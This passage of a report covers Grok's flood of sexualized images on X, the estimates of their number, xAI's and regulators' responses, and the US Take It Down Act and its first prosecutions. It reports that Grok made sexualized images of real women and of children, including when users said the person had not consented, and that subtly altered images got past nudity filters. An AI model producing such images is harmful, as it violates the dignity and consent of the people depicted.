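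The Times ran 525,000 of these images through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualized images of women. Ahmed's group used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period, and counted men and children as well as women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group found 12,995 sexualized images, or 65% of the sample, which it scaled up to about three million.

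The group also found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because that count is so small, the estimate could be off by chance, and the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 even if the group classified every image correctly.

Neither total measures how many women were undressed against their will. The group counted swimwear as sexualized and didn't look at the prompts. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explained that the group's figure therefore can't separate altered photos of real people from invented ones, or show who had agreed. Computer Weekly reported on a third study, in which AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, mostly from the last week of December, and found people in "minimal attire" in over half the images. About 81% of those people appeared to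 be women.

Conger and colleagues compared the flood of images with the much smaller collection of videos on MrDeepFakes. The comparison gives a sense of how quickly the images appeared, but a bikini picture made from a one-line request is not equivalent to an explicit video that took hours to make.

### What X and xAI did

Musk first laughed at the pictures and praised X's growth in users, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). On 8 January X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images. The following week X said it would block requests to show real people in revealing clothing. Grok then blocked most requests to put women in bikinis, but it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and its separate app and website still made sexual images in private.

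A colleague of Cole's at 404 Media later found that verified accounts on X, which pays users for engagement, were posting most of the slightly altered pictures known as subtlefakes. The colleague also found Grok's watermark on some of the pictures. Subtlefakes contain no nudity, so they can get past filters meant to block it.

xAI has since blamed users. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that xAI had sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. In November the company, by then part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, said that "bad actors" had deliberately worked around its safeguards and that it had acted promptly.

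That is hard to reconcile with what happened in January, when people made their requests publicly and in plain words. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) says Reuters found that Grok would make sexualized images even when users stated that the person had not consented. Harrison Dupré writes that the American centre that collects tips about child abuse images considers over 90% of xAI's tips useless because they lack key information.

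Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under their consumer protection laws on 23 November 2026. Rankin (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, that Virginia's lawyers say Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and placed few limits on sexual content. They also argue that charging for the feature "simply made that generation profitable". Both states rely heavily on journalists' investigations of Grok. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

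Regulators have been slow too. Britain's regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation on 12 January and welcomed X's new limits three days later. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open in mid-October. By then X had tightened its age checks, and Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content and X's handling of reports and complaints, the same kind of process in which Chew's efforts with YouTube had stalled.

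The European Commission had not decided its own case by early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of the three annual risk reports it had filed. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on its service as a "low risk item".

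## Deepfake laws and the Take It Down Act

Almost every American state had a deepfake law by the time Grok began generating images of undressed women on X. Cole (2025), in *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now*, counted Michigan as the 48th, after Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed two bills on 26 August 2025. The exceptions were New Mexico and Missouri.

In Michigan, making a sexual deepfake of an identifiable person without written consent is now a misdemeanor if the maker knew, or should have known, that it would cause harm. The maker faces up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $3,000, even if they never post the image. The offence becomes a felony if the person shown loses money, or if the maker puts the image on any website, hopes to profit from it, means to harass or extort the person shown, runs a site or app for making deepfakes, or has a previous conviction. The misdemeanor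 therefore mainly covers images that stay off the public web.

The figure of 48 may be slightly high, because Cole also describes laws as "either pending or enacted" in every state but those two. A week earlier, the National Association of Attorneys General had cited a May 2025 count of only 32 states with laws similar to the new federal one. The counts probably differ because they define deepfake laws differently. Some laws are much narrower than Michigan's, and Cole noted that Wisconsin's protected only minors. According to the association, every state has some law against NCII, but many of these laws don't cover AI-generated images.

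Michigan's law applies to people who make deepfakes but not to platforms. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, applies to both.

### Where the Act came from

Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored the Take It Down Act, which passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2. Miers, in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, traces the law to October 2023, when high school students used undressing apps on two classmates, whose families later asked Congress to act. Beck, in *Fake Images and Real Victims*, also credits the school cases, including Elliston Berry's, who was 14 when a classmate made explicit images of her.

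Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, heads the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against NCII. Williams (2025), in *A “Victory for Survivors” or “Bittersweet News”*, quotes her saying that the Act uses much of the language of a model law she first drafted in 2013.

None of these accounts of the Act's origins credits Cole, and no published source appears to show that her reporting influenced a particular law. Franks's first draft came four years before Cole's first article. The clearest trace of Cole's work is in the Act's full title, which includes the word "Deepfakes", an obscure Reddit username until she wrote about it. But the word was in general use long before 2024, so its use there is weak evidence that anyone in Congress had read Cole. In *Digital Forgeries, Real Felonies*, a podcast by DiResta, Franks and colleagues (2025), Franks objected to naming the problem after the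 user who helped create it, and was glad that the Act's text uses "digital forgery".

### What the Act punishes

The Act makes it a federal crime, in certain circumstances, to publish an intimate image of someone online without their consent. The image can be real or a digital forgery, the Act's term for a realistic computer-made intimate image of an identifiable person. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal summary for members of Congress, gives these maximum prison terms:

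| Offence | Adult shown | Minor shown |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real image or a digital forgery | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a digital forgery | 18 months | 30 months |

When a forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it without consent, and either meant to cause harm or did cause it. They must also prove that what it shows is not a matter of public concern, and that the adult had not voluntarily exposed it "in a public or commercial setting". When the forgery shows a minor, they must prove instead that the defendant meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone.

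Unlike Michigan's law, the Act doesn't punish making a deepfake. A man who makes a fake nude of an adult coworker and keeps it to himself commits no crime under the Act. Messaging it to a friend might not be a crime under the Act either, because it doesn't define "publish", and the Congressional Research Service thinks a court could read the word as requiring a wider audience.

The image also has to be realistic and explicit. Miers explains that a forgery counts only if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a real picture, which might rule out the Gal Gadot clip that Cole described in 2017. Feiner (2026) points out in *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here* that some of Grok's pictures may not be explicit enough.

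### One removal request

The Act's second part, notice and removal, took effect on 19 May 2026. A platform must take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, even if no one has identified who posted it.

The rule applies only to covered platforms, meaning public websites and apps that mainly carry what their users post, or that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images as part of their business. Social networks clearly qualify. Email providers, internet access providers, and sites that mostly show material they chose themselves, such as streaming services, do not. Miers thinks private messaging apps arguably qualify, but nobody can be sure until a court decides.

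The network must explain in plain language how to make a request. A typical page, Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, requires a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a short good-faith statement that someone published it without consent. The teacher doesn't have to prove any of this, and she can authorise somebody else to write for her, which would suit people who, like Joanne Chew, get help from an investigator.

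Under the Take It Down Act, a platform has 48 hours after receiving a victim's request to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove any identical copies it knows of. A cropped version may not count as identical, and a new fake does not, so the victim might have to submit repeated requests.

If the network ignores her, the teacher can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency that enforces this part of the Act. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) describes such complaints as a way to hold platforms accountable. The agency can seek up to $53,088 per violation, but the Act doesn't expressly give her a right to sue the network or the person who posted the image.

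A victim may have the right to sue under other laws. A 2022 federal law lets people sue over real intimate images, but the National Association of Attorneys General considers it unsettled whether the law covers forgeries. Some states, including New York, allow lawsuits over both real and forged images. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would guarantee a federal right to sue over forgeries, was stalled in the House as of August 2025, according to the association. Cole writes in her survey that suing an abuser, or even reporting one, is still "difficult, expensive, and re-traumatizing in most cases."

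The removal rule may not even cover the teacher's image, because it mentions only "intimate visual depictions" and not digital forgeries. Franks argued that Congress had accidentally left deepfakes out. The Congressional Research Service thinks courts could read the rule either way, but notes that the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. That makes Franks's reading the weaker one. The FTC also tells the public that the rule covers images "whether the images are real or fake", though a court could disagree.

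### The risk to lawful speech

Cole also warned in her survey that the Act could be used against lawful speech, especially with the Trump administration's FTC enforcing it. She credited this point to the technology site The Verge and supported it with her June 2024 interview with Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Ruane told her that social media companies can't reliably recognise deepfakes, so they would guess, and marginalised groups would suffer most from the mistakes. Ruane feared companies would avoid the risk by banning any edited video, "which is like every single TikTok video".

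The Act that passed a year later is narrower than that. Its removal rule only requires platforms to answer requests about intimate images and look for copies, not to search for deepfakes, so an ordinary edited video is fairly safe unless someone falsely reports it as an intimate image. But Ruane was right about the incentives, because the Act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, while one that leaves up an unlawful image risks a penalty. Becca Branum, Ruane's colleague, pointed out that a single post earns a platform almost nothing, so it has little reason to risk leaving one up.

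False reports are also easy to make under the Take It Down Act. Someone who sends a false copyright complaint can face penalties, and the uploader can contest the removal, but the Act has neither safeguard. Even with those safeguards, the National Association of Attorneys General notes, platforms tend to remove material without checking whether a copyright claim is legitimate. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, expected legal pornography and other consensual sexual images to be the most vulnerable. Representative Frank Pallone proposed an amendment to guard against false reports, but it failed.

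Cole quoted a further warning from the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative that platforms close to the administration "may feel emboldened to simply ignore reports of NCII", while others might struggle to find the real complaints among the false ones. Franks told Feiner that the administration could also use the removal rule against platforms it dislikes, such as Wikipedia, or against educational material for gay and transgender teenagers. Trump had given her some reason to worry by telling Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". Franks is particularly credible as a critic because she had wanted a federal law for over a decade. She supports most of the criminal part but calls the removal rule a "poison pill".

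Supporters mostly replied that victims needed help now. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher who had found deepfakes of herself, told Williams that young women "couldn't wait another moment, and neither could I." The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, predicted that the Act would prevent abuse on a mass scale. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar TAKE IT DOWN Act Leads to Conviction*, Cruz said big technology companies could no longer "turn a blind eye". These are good reasons for a removal rule, but they don't explain why it has no appeals process.

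Conner, who shared some of the critics' worries, came closer to an answer when he pointed out that platforms have to balance checks on false reports against the burden on someone reporting a humiliating image. That is a reasonable argument for a short form. A right of appeal could also be hard on victims if it worked like the copyright system, where a contested claim can end up in court. But Congress could have added a penalty for knowingly false requests, which would place very little burden on honest victims.

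### The performer whose body is used

Cole's other criticism predates the Act. In *Laws About Deepfakes Can’t Leave Sex Workers Behind*, a 404 Media essay about the federal bills then under discussion, she argued that there are "at least two people in every deepfake". One is the person whose face appears, and the other, almost always a porn performer, is the person whose body appears with their face covered by the software. Cole wrote that people usually treat the first as the only victim.

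The point holds for face-swapping, and Alia Janine had made much the same one in Cole's first article. But "every" is too strong, because an undressing app generates a body that isn't any particular person's.

The Act does little for a performer whose face is replaced in a deepfake. To be an "identifiable individual", someone must appear at least partly in the image and show a face, likeness or other recognisable feature. Face-swapping removes the most obvious of these, the performer's face. A performer with a distinctive tattoo or birthmark might still qualify, but one without such a feature would have difficulty.

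The next obstacle is the requirement that the person hadn't voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a commercial setting. A porn performer did that when making the original film. Miers fears that courts could read this phrase to exclude anyone who has ever sold sexual images, even when somebody publishes a different picture of them without consent. That reading would also exclude a porn performer whose face appears in a deepfake, so the wording could leave sex workers unprotected in both of the roles Cole describes, as the person whose body is used and the person whose face is used.

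The removal rule offers the performer slightly more, because it doesn't contain the commercial exception. A recognisable performer could try sending a request. The woman whose face appears can have the whole video removed, which also helps the performer, but the performer can't count on her to do so. Copyright often helps performers no more than it helped Chew.

### The case of James Strahler

In 2025, Cole reported at 404 Media that prosecutors had accused James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, of making violent, graphic deepfakes of former girlfriends and their families. Investigators had found searches for undressing apps and AI porn on his devices. Strahler became the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act.

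According to Beck, the case began when a woman ended a relationship and started getting texts from unknown numbers with nude pictures of her, some real and some fake. Strahler texted her sympathetically about the harassment while secretly responsible for it. Police arrested him and he received a protection order, but three months later one of the woman's coworkers began receiving the images. Police found two other former girlfriends among his targets. He had sent fakes to their mothers and threatened to share them more widely unless he received real nudes.

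A Columbus man harassed at least six women, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He also used the faces of boys from his community in sexual images, and posted over 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse.

Strahler pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. Only the forgery charge came from the Take It Down Act, and it was probably the narrowest part of the case. The Act took effect on 19 May 2025 and, according to A&E, prosecutors filed the federal charges on 23 June. Because criminal laws don't apply retroactively, the charge could cover only about the last month of a campaign that had started in December.

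The court later sentenced Strahler to 15 years. 404 Media's headline, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, is accurate, but it could make readers think the Act carries such a sentence. The single forgery count, which concerned adults, has a maximum of two years, so at least 13 of the 15 must come from the other crimes. Strahler would very likely have received a long prison sentence without the Act.

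His guilty plea also meant that no jury had to decide whether the fakes were "indistinguishable" from real images. Beck writes that the first woman could tell the fakes weren't right, because they looked glossy and the body didn't resemble hers. A defence lawyer could argue that such images don't meet that standard.

Two later cases may test the Act better. In May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged a 51-year-old man from New Jersey and a 20-year-old from Texas. The New Jersey man allegedly posted AI-made videos of politicians, actresses and musicians on a page with at least 2.1 million visits. The Texas man allegedly posted about 113 albums of at least 50 women, some made from school yearbook pictures. Beck describes accusations of publishing deepfakes, without a long campaign of threats like Strahler's, so the forgery charges matter much more. Beck doubts that prosecutors will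 be as interested in a man who targets one ex-girlfriend or classmate.

### Enforcement since May 2026

Prosecutors have also used the Act against websites. In June 2026, the United States seized two domains with hundreds of thousands of deepfake pornographic images and videos, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*.

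Much less is known about the removal rule. The FTC (2026) opened its complaints website on 19 May, after reminding 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit and X, of the deadline. Meta told Feiner that it had already been complying for several months. But neither the FTC nor the big platforms appear to have published how many images they have removed under the Act, or how many of those were lawful. DiResta and colleagues noted that outsiders could once check for abuse of copyright claims through Lumen, a public database of removal requests. Without a similar database for the Act, it is hard to tell whether the critics' fears about censorship have come true.

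The FTC sent warning letters on 20 May to 12 companies that offer undressing tools, its first known move against particular offenders. It told them they appeared to be breaking the law by giving people no way to request removal. No lawsuit against a platform seems to have followed by early December.

Undressing sites are reasonable targets, but the removal rule is badly suited to them. A company could satisfy the FTC by adding a request form and keep selling fake nudes. The women in the pictures would rarely use the form, because most wouldn't know the pictures existed.

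Other governments have targeted the tools themselves. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that an EU-wide ban had taken effect on 2 December. In the United States, San Francisco's city attorney demanded in July that Apple and Google remove 13 undressing apps from their stores. Minnesota passed a ban on the technology, and xAI sued to block it as unconstitutional. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) argues that people should shun both the apps and Grok's undressing feature, but agrees with xAI that Minnesota's law is far too broad.
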